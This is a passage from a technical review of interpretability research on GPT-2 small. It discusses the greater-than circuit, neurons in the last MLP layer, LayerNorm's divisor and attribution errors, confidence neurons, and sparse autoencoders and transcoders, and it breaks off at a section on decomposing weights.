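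Hanna and colleagues found the circuit by path patching, with altered prompts in which the starting year ended in 01. The circuit contains seven heads (L5H1, L5H5, L6H9, L7H10, L8H8, L8H11 and L9H1) that bring information about the starting year to the end of the prompt, and four MLP layers (L8 to L11) that use it. When only the circuit received the real prompt and the rest of the model received the altered one, the probability difference was 72.7%, or 89% of the original. When only the circuit received the altered prompt, the difference fell to −36.6%. Adding this circuit to the tally of heads would move L5H1, L7H10, L8H8 and L9H1 out of the bottom row, reducing it from 101 heads to 97.

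The MLPs in layers 9 and 10 directly raise the scores of years after the starting year, and the MLP in layer 11 does so for roughly the next 50 years. The layer 8 MLP works mostly through the later layers. Altering its direct contribution to the scores reduced performance by 14%, while altering its contribution through the other MLPs reduced it by 39%.

Hanna and colleagues then altered the direct contribution of each of the 3,072 neurons in L10 separately. Most had almost no effect. None of the important ones performs the comparison, and the formula for an MLP layer shows why. If neuron *k* has activation *a*ₖ(*s*) after starting year *s*, and the last LayerNorm's divisor is held fixed, its direct contribution to the score of ending *y* is

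*a*ₖ(*s*) × (**e**ᵧ · **v**ₖ)

where **e**ᵧ is the embedding of *y*, with LayerNorm's learned scale folded in, and **v**ₖ is the neuron's vector of output weights. The second factor doesn't depend on the starting year. The neuron can apply its fixed profile of raised and lowered years more or less strongly, but it can't move the cut-off from 32 to 61.

Several neurons with different profiles can together produce the comparison. When Hanna and colleagues added up the contributions of the ten most important neurons, they got a recognisable but imperfect comparison, and including more neurons made it sharper. We should expect this from the formula, because ten neurons can combine only ten profiles, while a perfectly sharp step for each of the 97 starting years in the study would need at least 97 profiles.

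This explains why the comparison needs many neurons, but not how each one gets the right activation. The researchers found that the inputs to the MLP layers are arranged in order of the starting year, but removing the main directions of this arrangement hardly changed the model's performance. Even when they erased all linearly readable information about the year from the heads' outputs, the probability difference only fell to 64.7%, so the model must also be using the year in some other form.

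It is also unclear whether the neurons compare numbers or look up memorised lists of later years. The circuit works on some other prompts, such as price ranges that start at a four-digit price beginning with "$17". However, it also activates when the right answer is a smaller number, as in "The war ended in the year 1732 and started in the year 17", and the model wrongly predicts later years. Given "1732 is smaller than 17", the model repeats 32, using a different set of components. Hanna and colleagues place the mechanism somewhere between memorisation and general arithmetic.

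### A program in the last MLP layer?

The greater-than study explains a group of neurons on one kind of sentence. In *Darkness Visible*, Balogh tries to describe the entire last MLP layer (L11) on ordinary text and concludes that it contains a "fully legible routing program" of 27 neurons. The layer's other neurons, about 3,040, remain unexplained.

Seven of the 27 neurons are consensus neurons, which fire on most tokens. The consensus count is the number of these seven that fire at a given token. It tends to be high at punctuation and common function words, and low at paragraph breaks and rare word pieces.

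The other 20 form what Balogh calls an exception handler. One of them, neuron 2123, mostly fires when the consensus count is low. Balogh sorts the 20 into three groups:

- Five core neurons, including 2123, fire almost always in these cases and push the prediction towards common tokens such as "the", "in" and the comma.
- Ten differentiators lower the scores of unsuitable candidates and help to complete word pieces.
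- Five specialists respond to boundaries between clauses or paragraphs.

The link between the consensus count and neuron 2123 is strong. In *The Discrete Charm of the MLP*, Balogh found that this neuron fired on 94.7% of tokens with a count of zero but only 0.5% of tokens with a count of seven. None of 1,000 random selections of seven frequently active neurons and one rarely active neuron showed a difference this large. An untrained model didn't show the pattern, so the architecture alone doesn't explain it.

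The count also predicts how much the layer matters. The table combines results from Balogh's two papers. The middle column shows how much the layer changes the average probability of the correct next token, and the last column shows how much perplexity rises without the layer.

| Consensus count | Change in average probability | Rise in perplexity without the layer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.187 | 43.3% |
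| 1 | +0.094 | 32.6% |
| 2 | +0.045 | 31.6% |
| 3 | +0.030 | 26.7% |
| 4 | +0.014 | 19.1% |
| 5 | −0.004 | 17.6% |
| 6 | −0.014 | 14.7% |
| 7 | −0.020 | 10.1% |

The last column shows that removing the layer raises perplexity at every count. This conflicts with Balogh's conclusion, drawn from the middle column, that the layer turns from helpful to harmful between counts of four and five. The papers define firing slightly differently, so the rows don't contain exactly the same tokens, but the earlier paper has the same conflict within its own data. At a count of seven, the layer multiplies the average probability of the right token by 0.85, yet removing it still raises perplexity by 10.1%.

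Both results can be true because loss depends on the logarithm of the probability. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the layer lowers the probability of one correct token from 0.90 to 0.80 and raises that of another from 0.01 to 0.03. The average probability falls from 0.455 to 0.415, but the average loss improves from 2.36 to 1.86 nats. The layer may be making the model less confident, which raises the loss a little when the model is right and lowers it a lot when the model is wrong. At a count of seven, the layer also moves 7,674 correct tokens into first place and 3,530 out of it. So "harmful" is accurate only if we judge the layer by average probability, which GPT-2 wasn't trained to improve.

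### How legible is it?

Balogh also measured what happens to perplexity when the named neurons are set to zero.

| Neurons set to zero | Change in perplexity |
|---|---|
| 5 core neurons | +0.2% |
| 10 differentiators | +1.3% |
| 5 specialists | −0.3% |
| All 20 | +2.1% |

An increase of 2.1% is about 0.02 nats. Removing the whole layer raises the loss by about 0.15 nats, so the 20 neurons account for roughly an eighth of the layer's contribution. That is a lot for fewer than 1% of the layer's neurons, but most of the contribution still comes from neurons that nobody can interpret. The core neurons account for 54% of the size of the layer's output when the exception handler is active, yet they hardly affect the predictions.

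Balogh writes the account as pseudocode, with a line that begins "if exception", but says that it is diagnostic, not causal. The "if" describes which neurons tend to be active together, not a step in the computation. Neuron 2123 indicates that the consensus has broken down, but it doesn't cause the other neurons to respond. It couldn't do so directly, since neurons in the same layer don't receive each other's outputs. Setting neuron 2123 to zero, or forcing it to fire, changes perplexity by less than 0.1%.

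The layer's output equals the sum of the named groups and the rest, apart from rounding errors. That doesn't support the interpretation, because it would be true of any way of sorting the neurons into groups. The labels are even less secure. They are based on the tokens that activate the neurons and the tokens that the neurons promote. Four of the 20 neurons (584, 2123, 2378 and 2910) have the same numbers as L11 neurons that *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes as acting mainly through the last LayerNorm, an effect that can't be identified from promoted tokens.

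Even the firing rates are uncertain. With a threshold of 0.1, neuron 2123 fires on 11.3% of tokens in the earlier paper and 70.9% in the later one. The later paper also counts activations below −0.1 as firing, which probably explains much of the gap, because GELU's output can be slightly negative. But it doesn't explain why the neuron exceeds 1.0 on 6.2% of tokens in one paper and 11.3% in the other.

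Replacing the activations of the 27 neurons with written rules, as in the French neuron example, would be a stronger test of legibility. For now, the program describes which neurons fire together, with some evidence about how much they matter.

### Facts in the last layer

Since the named neurons contribute so little, the other 3,040 might contain the model's knowledge of facts. Balogh tested this on 160 prompts with factual answers. For each prompt, Balogh added up the contributions of these neurons, starting with the largest, and checked how highly the sum ranked the right answer among all 50,257 tokens.

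The answer reached the top ten in only 18 cases, or 11%. Most successes were phrases with few plausible endings, such as "300,000 km per", where "second" ranked first. For a prompt about the capital of France, "Paris" ranked 6,092nd, although the full model ranked it fifth. None of the 15 capitals reached the top ten.

Balogh also examined knowledge neurons, a term from earlier work on BERT for neurons that appear to store a particular fact. The method for finding them looks for neurons whose activations strongly influence the right answer. On 20 prompts, it kept selecting many of the same L11 neurons, whatever the fact. When Balogh set the 20 selected neurons to zero, the probability of the right answer rose by 8 percentage points on average. These neurons can't have been supplying the facts, and seem to have been pushing the model towards common words instead.

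These results suggest that L11 mostly adjusts an answer that is already in the residual stream, but they don't show where the answer came from. It could have come from attention heads, as Balogh argues, but earlier MLP layers also write to the residual stream, and the test didn't cover them. Other researchers have found that middle MLP layers promote the correct answer in factual prompts.

### Do other layers have the same structure?

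Balogh searched all twelve layers for groups of neurons like the core group in L11, using the Jaccard similarity between two neurons, which is the number of tokens on which both fire divided by the number on which at least one fires. The highest value in L11's core group is 0.998. No other layer had a pair above 0.384, so Balogh concludes that the readable structure appears only at the end of the model.

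This comparison is flawed because Balogh used an automatic search in the other layers, but the figure of 0.998 comes from neurons that were already known. The same search on L11 gave a highest value of 0.123. It missed the structure in the one layer where Balogh says it exists, so it could have missed similar structures in other layers.

The earlier paper also reports consensus structure in six layers, L0 and L7 to L11, although it names no clear consensus neurons in L9. It describes L4 to L6 as diffuse, with no neurons that stand out in this way. L11 may well be the clearest case, but the evidence doesn't show that it is the only one.

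We also don't know whether larger models have a similar pattern. Balogh checked neurons with the same index numbers in GPT-2 medium and large and found nothing comparable. But the order of neurons within a layer is arbitrary, so neuron 2123 in one model has no particular relation to neuron 2123 in another. A fair test would search the whole final layer of each model.

### Replacing neurons with a linear map

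Some MLP layers may be simpler than their thousands of neurons suggest. In the third paper, Balogh (2026), in *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted*, replaced MLP layers with linear maps. If **x** is the input to the layer, the replacement is

MLP(**x**) ≈ **Ax** + **b**

with the matrix **A** and the vector **b** fitted to the layer's real outputs on 10,000 tokens. The detailed results are for GPT-2 medium and large, not GPT-2 small. In GPT-2 medium, replacing one layer everywhere raised perplexity by as little as 1.6% in the middle of the model and by 12.3% in the last layer. Replacing the first layer was catastrophic.

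Balogh then added a simple classifier, called a gate, that chooses between the linear map and the real layer at each position. With this gate, the linear map could replace a layer at 25–56% of positions while raising perplexity by less than 1%. In four of the 23 layers tested in GPT-2 medium, perplexity fell slightly.

Whether a token needs the real layer depends on its context, and the gate doesn't work by recognising certain words. Balogh listed 221 tokens that seemed to need the real layer on one set of Wikipedia articles. Of the 149 that could be checked on other articles, only 47 still met the standard, and for 40 the linear map did better on average. The gate doesn't predict individual cases well from context either. It succeeds mainly because the choice makes little difference at most positions. In layer 12 of GPT-2 medium, using the linear map raises the loss by a median of 0.003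 nats, but by at least 0.45 nats at the worst 5% of positions.

The small increases in perplexity were also measured by replacing one layer at a time. When Balogh replaced twelve middle layers of GPT-2 medium at once, perplexity rose by 246%. Further training reversed much of that increase, but it also changed the rest of the model, so the result no longer explains the original weights.

It is unclear how far this applies to GPT-2 small. Pythia 160M has the same number of layers and the same width, but the smallest degradation among its tested layers was 8.6%. The degradation may be smaller within the GPT-2 family. In GPT-2 small, the average error of the linear approximation grows steadily after the early layers, from 12 in L4 to 36 in L10. Balogh tried to fit this error with polynomials of degree two to seven. On the tokens where the error was largest, the polynomials explained at most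 6% of its variance in L9 and 26% in L11. The nonlinear part of these layers therefore doesn't seem to follow a simple smooth formula.

Even an accurate linear map would not explain the MLP layer it replaces. For GPT-2 small, **A** and **b** would contain 590,592 numbers, an eighth as many as the layer itself, and nobody would know what those numbers meant. A small rise in perplexity after the replacement may also just mean that the layer contributes little. If removing a layer raised perplexity by 2% and replacing it with a linear map raised it by 1.6%, the map would have prevented only about a fifth of the increase.

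A linear map would still help researchers see directly what the layer does to information passing from an earlier head to a later one. The map has no thresholds, so they could multiply its matrix by the earlier head's output matrix and the later head's input matrix. They could do this in GPT-2 small for any middle layer where the map recovers most of the loss from ablation. They would then have to explain separately the positions where the map fails, which are where the individual neurons matter most.

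## LayerNorm

Even if a linear map could replace an MLP layer exactly, researchers couldn't simply multiply that map by a later head's weights, because the LayerNorm in between isn't linear. Researchers know exactly what LayerNorm computes, but it is less clear how the trained model uses it and how much error comes from treating it as a constant.

### What folds into the weights

For a vector **x** of 768 numbers with mean μ, the formula is

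LN(**x**) = **γ** ⊙ (**x** − μ) / σ + **β**, with σ = √(Σ(*x*ₕ − μ)² / 768 + ε)

Here ⊙ multiplies entry by entry, **γ** and **β** are the learned scale and shift, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.

Most of this can be moved into the neighbouring weights. If the next layer multiplies its input by a matrix **W** and adds a bias **b**, then

**W**(**γ** ⊙ **z** + **β**) + **b** = (**W** diag(**γ**)) **z** + (**Wβ** + **b**), with **z** = (**x** − μ) / σ

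so a researcher can build the scale into a new matrix and the shift into a new bias. Subtracting the mean is also linear, so it can go into the weights too. The folded model makes the same predictions, and all the LayerNorm parameters have disappeared into other parts. Only the division by σ is left. It has no parameters of its own, but no fixed matrix can perform it because σ is different for every vector.

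LayerNorm's division makes the effect of one component depend on all the others. Suppose the residual stream has four entries and two components, A and B, write to it. A writes (3, 3, −3, −3) and B writes (4, −4, 4, −4). The output weights are (1, 1, −1, −1) for "mat" and (1, −1, −1, 1) for "rug".

| | A alone | A and B |
|---|---|---|
| Residual stream | (3, 3, −3, −3) | (7, −1, 1, −7) |
| σ | 3 | 5 |
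| Score of "mat" | 12/3 = 4 | 12/5 = 2.4 |
| Score of "rug" | 0 | 0 |
| Odds of "mat" against "rug" | 55 to 1 | 11 to 1 |

B is at right angles to the output weights of both words, so it adds nothing to either score directly. But it lowers the score of "mat" by 1.6 by making the divisor larger. Direct logit attribution leaves out this effect because it holds the divisor at 5, so it assigns 2.4 to A and 0 to B.

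### Removing the division

Replacing σ with a constant tests how much the model depends on the division. *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning* (Heimersheim, 2024) was the first to do this for GPT-2 small. Replacing every σ at once made the loss undefined or left it far above 20 nats, much worse than guessing evenly among all tokens. But the model recovered when Heimersheim removed the divisions a few at a time and kept training it in between. The first position initially needed its own constant because its vector is unusually long.

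Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, improved the procedure and applied it to all four sizes of GPT-2. For GPT-2 small it works as follows:

1. Fine-tune the intact model for 20 steps on OpenWebText.
2. Replace σ before the MLP in L0 with its current average, train for two more steps, then do the same in L1, and so on up to L11.
3. Repeat this for the inputs to the queries and keys, then for the inputs to the values.
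4. Replace σ in the final LayerNorm at step 104, and continue training until step 300.

An extra penalty during training discourages σ at the final LayerNorm from varying between positions. The run uses about 157 million tokens and takes an hour and a half on one GPU.

The table shows the loss in nats. The Pile is a large mixed collection of text, and the filtered version excludes texts containing tokens that OpenWebText lacks.

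| GPT-2 small | OpenWebText | The Pile | The Pile, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|
| As released | 3.101 | 2.845 | 2.790 |
| After ordinary fine-tuning | 3.013 | 2.851 | 2.811 |
| Without normalization | 3.080 | 2.885 | 2.876 |

Removing the division raises the loss on OpenWebText by 0.067 nats, or about 7% in perplexity, compared with the model in the second row, which had the same number of training steps and the same learning rates but kept its LayerNorm. This control didn't have the penalty on σ, so some of the increase could come from the penalty. The model without normalization has a lower loss than the one OpenAI released, but it has had 300 extra steps of training on this kind of text, which lowers the loss by itself.

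Heimersheim's best run had a smaller gap of 0.034 nats (3.000 against 2.966) after 1,200 steps. Baroni and colleagues found that training for longer left the gap about the same.

Baroni and colleagues conclude that LayerNorm can't play a substantial role in language modelling. That is reasonable as a claim about what this kind of model needs, though the gap in loss isn't trivial. Heimersheim roughly estimates that a 0.05-nat difference is equivalent to shrinking the model from 117 to 93 million parameters. The result is also weak evidence about what the released weights use, because they fail completely without LayerNorm's division until further training changes them.

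### The error in direct logit attribution

Baroni and colleagues used the modified model to check direct logit attribution. For each head, they subtracted its output **c** from the final residual stream **r**, recalculated the divisor, and measured how much the score of the correct next token changed. They compared this direct effect with the estimate that keeps the old divisor:

error = average |estimate − direct effect| / average |direct effect|

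Across 1,000 texts of 512 tokens each, the error was 49% in the released model (95% confidence interval 30% to 66%), 58% after ordinary fine-tuning, and zero in the model without normalization. The zero follows from the algebra, because the two quantities are equal when the divisor is constant.

This matters for a lot of earlier work. *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) describes freezing the divisor as a widely used trick and cites the study of the name circuit as an example. McDougall and colleagues also froze it in their study of L10H7. With the divisor frozen, the contributions still add up exactly to the real score, so an average error of 49% doesn't mean that those results are half wrong. The contributions correctly describe how the score is made up, but they are poor predictions of what would happen without a component.

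A formula from *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* helps to show which results are most at risk. If removing a head changes the divisor from σ to σ′, and nothing else responds, then

change in score = (σ/σ′ − 1) × score + (σ/σ′) × change in the head's direct contribution

Frozen-divisor estimates leave out the first term, which is proportional to the whole score. If removing a head shrinks the divisor by 2% and the score is 15, the missing term is 0.3, which could easily be larger than the head's own contribution. The formula also applies to the difference between two scores. In the name task, the average lead of "Mary" over "John" is only 3.56, so the same 2% change would give a missing term of about 0.07. Results about such differences are therefore probably much more accurate than one would expect from the 49%, at least for heads with large effects. Estimates of small contributions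 to a single token's score are the least reliable, especially if no intervention supports them.

LayerNorm's divisor also explains part of self-repair. Removing a head usually reduces the norm of the residual stream, which shrinks the divisor and amplifies what remains. On the tokens where one head in Pythia 160M mattered most, the divisor shrank in 91% of cases under resample ablation, 99% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation. Across several models, this effect offset very roughly 30% of a head's direct effect on such tokens. The study presents that figure as evidence that the effect is real, not as a precise measurement. Some apparent backup behaviour may therefore come from rescaling, without any other component taking over the removed head's job.

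### Attribution patching

Researchers expected removing LayerNorm to help with attribution patching as well. This method approximates ordinary patching, which needs a separate run of the model for every component. It uses the gradient of the output with respect to each activation **a**:

estimated effect = gradient · (**a** on the other prompt − **a** on this prompt)

Attribution patching estimates the effects of all components with one backward pass, but the estimates are accurate only if the output changes roughly linearly between the two activations. LayerNorm seemed a likely cause of the errors because scaling up its input vector leaves its output unchanged, so the gradient in that direction is zero.

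Baroni and colleagues compared the two methods on 480 prompts from the name task, using the residual stream before each layer. The estimates were no better in the model without normalization. The average improvement was −0.026, with a standard deviation of 0.082 across layers.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, found that most of the error in attribution patching comes from how the rest of the network responds to the change. They treat LayerNorm as nearly linear under normal conditions, which would leave attention and the neurons' GELU curves as the main causes. On the name task in GPT-2 small, the usual estimates for the five most important components were off by 18%. Correcting for the curvature of the response, calculated in five small steps, reduced this to 3%. The error can hide important heads. L4H11 ranked seventh by its true effect but 27th by attribution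 patching, which underestimated the effect by a factor of 4.4.

However, LayerNorm may still be part of the problem. In *RelP*, Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025) calculated the estimates while holding constant the LayerNorm divisor, the attention weights and the factor by which GELU multiplies its input. Their estimates agreed better with real patching in every model they tested, including GPT-2 small, with the largest gains for MLP outputs and the residual stream. This is compatible with the result from the modified model if the gain comes mostly from holding the other two constant, or if the divisor matters only in combination with them. Holding each of the three constant separately in GPT-2 small would show which explanation is right.

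### Confidence neurons

In the example above, B makes the model less confident without promoting any word. Some neurons in GPT-2 small's last MLP layer do almost exactly this. Stolfo and colleagues call them entropy neurons, and others call them confidence neurons. Their output weights are unusually large but have very little direct effect on any token's score.

Confidence neurons can lower the model's confidence through the final LayerNorm because the unembedding is nearly insensitive to some directions of the residual stream. Stolfo and colleagues decomposed the unembedding matrix into 768 directions, ordered by how strongly each one affects the token scores. From around direction 755 onward, the direct effect is almost zero, and the confidence neurons write almost entirely into these last dozen or so directions. When one of these neurons fires, it lengthens the residual stream vector,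 so the final LayerNorm divides by a larger standard deviation and all the scores move closer together. The most likely token usually stays the same but gets a lower probability.

To test this, Stolfo and colleagues fixed a neuron's activation at its average and measured the change in loss twice, once normally and once with the divisor held at its original value:

share of the effect through LayerNorm = 1 − (change with fixed divisor) / (normal change)

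The share was about 80% for the confidence neurons in GPT-2 small. Fixing the divisor made no significant difference for 100 random neurons from the same layer.

Through this mechanism, neuron 2378 in L11 slightly raises the loss when the model is right but prevents very large losses when the model is confidently wrong. In one text, the model strongly but wrongly expects "otherapy" after "Mes", and the neuron fires and reduces the loss. It also fires when a text repeats itself. On repeated sequences, keeping its activation from rising above its earlier average reduced the entropy of the predictions, a measure of how spread out they are, by up to 70%. Its activation fell substantially when the researchers forced the induction head L5H1 to attend only to the first token, and fell further when they did the same to L5H5 and L6H9. Induction heads therefore causally affect this neuron, but the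 steps in between are mostly unexplained.

It is also unclear why training leaves a dozen directions nearly unused. Dropout may contribute. Stolfo and colleagues compared two versions of Pythia 160M and found that the weakest directions were even weaker in the one trained with dropout.

Baroni and colleagues confirmed that confidence neurons in GPT-2 small and medium stop working when the divisor is removed, as expected if they work through it. The neurons still have large output weights that hardly affect the scores, but without the divisor, fixing the activations of the top three at their averages barely changes the loss. The modified models are also overconfident. In GPT-2 medium, the average entropy fell from 2.86 to 2.53 nats, and the average gap between confidence and accuracy rose from about 2 to 3.4 percentage points.

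### What the modified model can stand in for

The loss of working confidence neurons doesn't explain why GPT-2 small predicts worse without LayerNorm. Baroni and colleagues disabled the top three confidence neurons in a model fine-tuned with LayerNorm intact, which gave it about the same entropy as the model without LayerNorm. Its loss was still about 0.06 nats lower, which is nearly the whole original gap. They suggest that removing LayerNorm forces the attention and MLP layers to handle inputs that vary more in size, but they haven't tested this.

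Some of LayerNorm's benefit may come from how it handles unusual text. After the division, the centred vector always has a length of about 27.7 (the square root of 768), which limits how extreme the scores can get. Without the division, they have no such limit. The modified GPT-2 XL had an average loss of 130 nats on the unfiltered Pile because of three texts out of 10,000. Those texts contained tabs and other characters missing from OpenWebText, and the loss on single tokens reached the millions. GPT-2 small had no comparable failure, but an average over ordinary web text could hide milder failures.

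Heimersheim proposed studying the modified GPT-2 small instead of the original, because its parts are easier to separate, but didn't know whether findings about one would hold for the other. The patching results on the name task look similar in both. But in the modified GPT-2 medium, the first position's vector no longer becomes much longer than the others, and the share of heads with an attention sink falls from 55% to 45%. Ordinary fine-tuning also weakens the confidence neurons, so some differences may come from fine-tuning rather than from removing LayerNorm.

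Researchers could check this by repeating the best-supported analyses of the original GPT-2 small, such as those of the name circuit and of copy suppression in L10H7, on all three versions of the model. If the same heads had the same roles in each, the modified model would be a reasonable substitute for studying attention circuits, but it still could not be used to study how the original regulates its confidence.

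## Sparse features and what they leave out

Most of the research described so far treats heads and neurons as the model's basic units, but many heads and neurons have several unrelated roles. Researchers have therefore looked for better units, first among directions in the activation vectors and more recently among pieces of the weight matrices.

### Superposition

The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, in which a layer represents more things than it has dimensions. At most 768 directions in the residual stream can be mutually perpendicular, but many thousands can be nearly perpendicular.

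Suppose a model has to represent three features in a vector of two numbers. It could give them the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), which are 120 degrees apart. To read a feature, it would take the dot product of the vector with that feature's direction and set negative results to zero.

| Active features | Vector | Dot products | What the model reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
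| 1 and 2 | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

A feature is recovered exactly when it is active alone, two active features are each recovered at half strength, and three cancel out. Superposition therefore works best for features that are rarely active together. The overlaps are also much smaller in 768 dimensions, where the cosine between two random directions is typically about 0.04.

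If GPT-2 small stores information this way, a neuron whose input weights overlap with several feature directions will respond to several unrelated things. Researchers would have to find the directions, because studying neurons more carefully wouldn't separate the features.

### Autoencoders and transcoders

A sparse autoencoder searches for these directions using only a record of the model's activations. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, give the standard version. For an activation vector **a**, each feature *j* has a strength *f*ⱼ, and the reconstruction **â** is a sum of feature directions **d**ⱼ:

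*f*ⱼ = max(0, **e**ⱼ · (**a** − **c**) + *b*ⱼ)

**â** = **c** + Σⱼ *f*ⱼ **d**ⱼ

Training adjusts the vectors **e**ⱼ, **d**ⱼ and **c** and the numbers *b*ⱼ to minimise, on average,

‖**a** − **â**‖² + λ Σⱼ *f*ⱼ

The squared error rewards accuracy, the sum of strengths penalises using many features, and λ sets the balance between them. Each **d**ⱼ must have length 1, because otherwise training could reduce the penalty without using fewer features, by shrinking the strengths and lengthening the directions.

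If only one feature is active and its true strength is *s*, the penalty moves the minimum to *f* = *s* − λ/2, so the autoencoder underestimates the feature's strength. Top-k autoencoders avoid this by dropping the penalty and keeping only the *k* strongest features.

An autoencoder trained on an MLP layer's output describes that output, but not how the layer computed it. A transcoder instead reads the layer's input **x** and predicts the output:

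MLP(**x**) ≈ **c** + Σⱼ *f*ⱼ(**x**) **d**ⱼ

A transcoder imitates the whole computation of an MLP layer with a much wider layer, in which few units are active at once. Each feature of a cross-layer transcoder reads the input of one MLP layer and writes to the output of that layer and every later one, so a single feature can replace a series of neurons that pass the same information along.

### Results for attention, MLPs and the residual stream

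In *Attention SAEs Scale to GPT-2 Small* (2024), Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues trained an autoencoder on the output of each attention layer. They measured loss recovered relative to setting that output to zero. To judge interpretability, they looked briefly at the first 30 features in each layer. A dead feature is one that never fires.

| Layer | Loss recovered | Active features per token | Live features judged interpretable | Dead features |
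|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | 99% | 3 | 97% | 13% |
| L1 | 78% | 20 | 87% | 49% |
| L2 | 90% | 16 | 95% | 20% |
| L3 | 84% | 15 | 75% | 8% |
| L4 | 88% | 15 | 100% | 5% |
| L5 | 85% | 20 | 82% | 40% |
| L6 | 82% | 19 | 75% | 28% |
| L7 | 83% | 19 | 70% | 58% |
| L8 | 76% | 20 | 64% | 37% |
| L9 | 83% | 21 | 85% | 48% |
| L10 | 85% | 16 | 81% | 41% |
| L11 | 89% | 8 | 66% | 84% |

Ten of the twelve autoencoders recovered more than 80% of the loss with about 20 or fewer active features. But that figure is measured against zero ablation, which is a lenient baseline, and some of the interpretability figures come from very few features. If the 30 features in layer 11 included dead ones at the usual rate, only about five were live.

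The features matched mechanisms that researchers had found in other ways. In L6, 158 features drew at least half their weight from the induction head L6H9, and 117 of these passed a test for induction. None of the comparison features passed. Some features in L9 raise the score of the next item in a series of numbers, dates or letters, mostly through L9H1. These features are a starting point for answering Nanda's question about how the model continues a numbered list. Another L9 feature predicts "half" after phrases like "two and a", which is surprising for attention because it requires combining two conditions. Kissane and colleagues warn that known mechanisms are easier to spot and are probably overrepresented among their examples.

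For the MLP layers, the same team gave only an informal comparison. When a reader reported recovering just 40% of some measure, the team replied that its own results were "slightly worse" than for attention but well above 40%.

High percentages are easier to get for the residual stream, because setting it to zero deletes everything the model has computed so far. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that zeroing it raises the loss from 3.1 to 10 nats. An autoencoder that recovers 98% of that increase still adds 0.14 nats, which raises perplexity by about 15%. A score of 98% for the residual stream could mean a larger increase in loss than a score of 80% for one attention layer.

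### Features for comparing years

Goodfire, an interpretability company, trained a cross-layer transcoder on GPT-2 small with 49,152 features for each layer, or 589,824 in total, of which 79 are active on average. Goodfire reports a token accuracy of 59%. This is presumably how often the model still picks the same most likely next token when the transcoder's outputs replace those of all its MLPs, since GPT-2 small itself doesn't predict the correct next token that often.

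The transcoder is also about 60 times as large as the MLP layers it replaces. It contains about 3.4 billion numbers, because each feature needs a separate output vector for every layer it writes to. Researchers hope that people can understand the few features that matter on a given text.

Goodfire tested this on the greater-than task, for which researchers already had an account based on neurons. It picked out the most influential features on one prompt, "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", then measured their effects for every possible starting year. Some were clearly relevant, but they didn't combine into a neat comparison:

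- A feature in L8 strongly promotes years after about 60 whatever the starting year is, so it can promote 62 even after 90.
- Another affects the scores only when the starting year is between 06 and 14, and promotes endings from about 10 to 30.
- A third promotes small numbers, which is usually wrong for this task.
- One promotes even endings after odd starting years. In other texts, it fires just before the second half of pairs such as "pros and cons".

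The narrow features look like entries in a lookup table. The model may work that way, or the transcoder may have divided a broader mechanism into special cases. Choosing features from one prompt also favours those that suit 1711.

Many features have measured effects that don't match the passages that activate them most. The L8 feature, for example, seems to respond to the largest year in a passage, but its effect on the scores hardly depends on the starting year. Goodfire suspects that features interact in ways that are missed by measuring each one in isolation.

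### Information in the reconstruction error

An autoencoder's error, **a** − **â**, would matter little if it were small random noise. Makelov and colleagues tested this on the name-copying task, where researchers know roughly what information the heads pass on. They built a dictionary by hand for three attributes: the indirect object's name, the subject's name, and which of the two comes first. Each feature is a head's average activation on prompts with one attribute value, such as "Mary" as the indirect object, minus its average over all prompts. The reconstruction is the overall average plus one feature for each attribute.

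The researchers compared these features with autoencoders in two ways:

1. For sufficiency, they replaced the activations of a group of heads with the reconstruction, and checked how much of the right name's lead survived.
2. For necessity, they replaced the activations with their average plus the reconstruction error. If the reconstruction contains everything relevant, this should hurt as much as using the average alone.

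The hand-built features and autoencoders trained on the task's own prompts did well on both. Autoencoders trained on ordinary web text didn't, which suggests that their errors contained information the model needs to choose names. Makelov and colleagues think that web text is a poor fit for the task. The same could happen on many other specialised tasks, which is a serious limitation for anyone who wants one dictionary for the whole model.

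The researchers also tried to change one attribute, such as the indirect object's name, by removing one feature and adding another. Standard autoencoders trained on the task were much worse at this than the hand-built features, but top-k versions were competitive. Autoencoders trained on web text did even worse. So an autoencoder can reconstruct activations well without separating the attributes someone might want to control.

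### Splitting, labels and interactions

Good reconstruction isn't enough, as an extreme case from Makelov and colleagues shows. With about 100,000 features, an autoencoder could have one for every combination of the two names and their order. It could then reconstruct each prompt almost perfectly with a single active feature, but it would have no separate feature for "Mary". In practice, they found that autoencoders tend to split what seems like one concept into several features. Larger dictionaries make this easier, so the number of features doesn't tell us how many things the model represents.

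Feature labels are another weak point. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, had language models write descriptions of features from a GPT-2 dictionary with about 131,000 entries, then judge from those descriptions which passages should activate each feature. The descriptions fitted strong activations better than weak ones, and they were worse when the labelling model had seen only the examples that activated the feature most strongly. In a harder test, a model wrote ten sentences that should activate a feature according to its description. For a significant fraction of the 300 descriptions tested, the sentences didn't activate the feature. The model may have written unsuitable sentences, or the descriptions may have left out necessary context.

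Some features can't be usefully described by the inputs that activate them. EleutherAI found one in a Pythia model that activates on unrelated function words and punctuation but promotes "she" and "her" in the output. Cost is less of an obstacle to labelling features, since EleutherAI estimated in July 2024 that labelling 1.5 million GPT-2 features would cost about $1,300 with an open model, compared with roughly $200,000 using earlier methods.

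Accurate labels still wouldn't explain how the features interact. Two dictionaries of 32,000 features each have about a billion possible pairs, and the strength of a connection can depend on attention and LayerNorm. Researchers usually trace connections on one prompt at a time, as Goodfire did. Nobody has combined such traces into an account of how the features work together on ordinary text.

### Decomposing the weights

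In May 2026, Goodfire published a method that splits the weights instead of the activations. Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, write each weight matrix as a sum of simple components, each of which reads one direction **r**ₖ and writes another, **w**ₖ:

**Wx** = Σₖ (**r**ₖ · **x**) **w**ₖ + **Δx**

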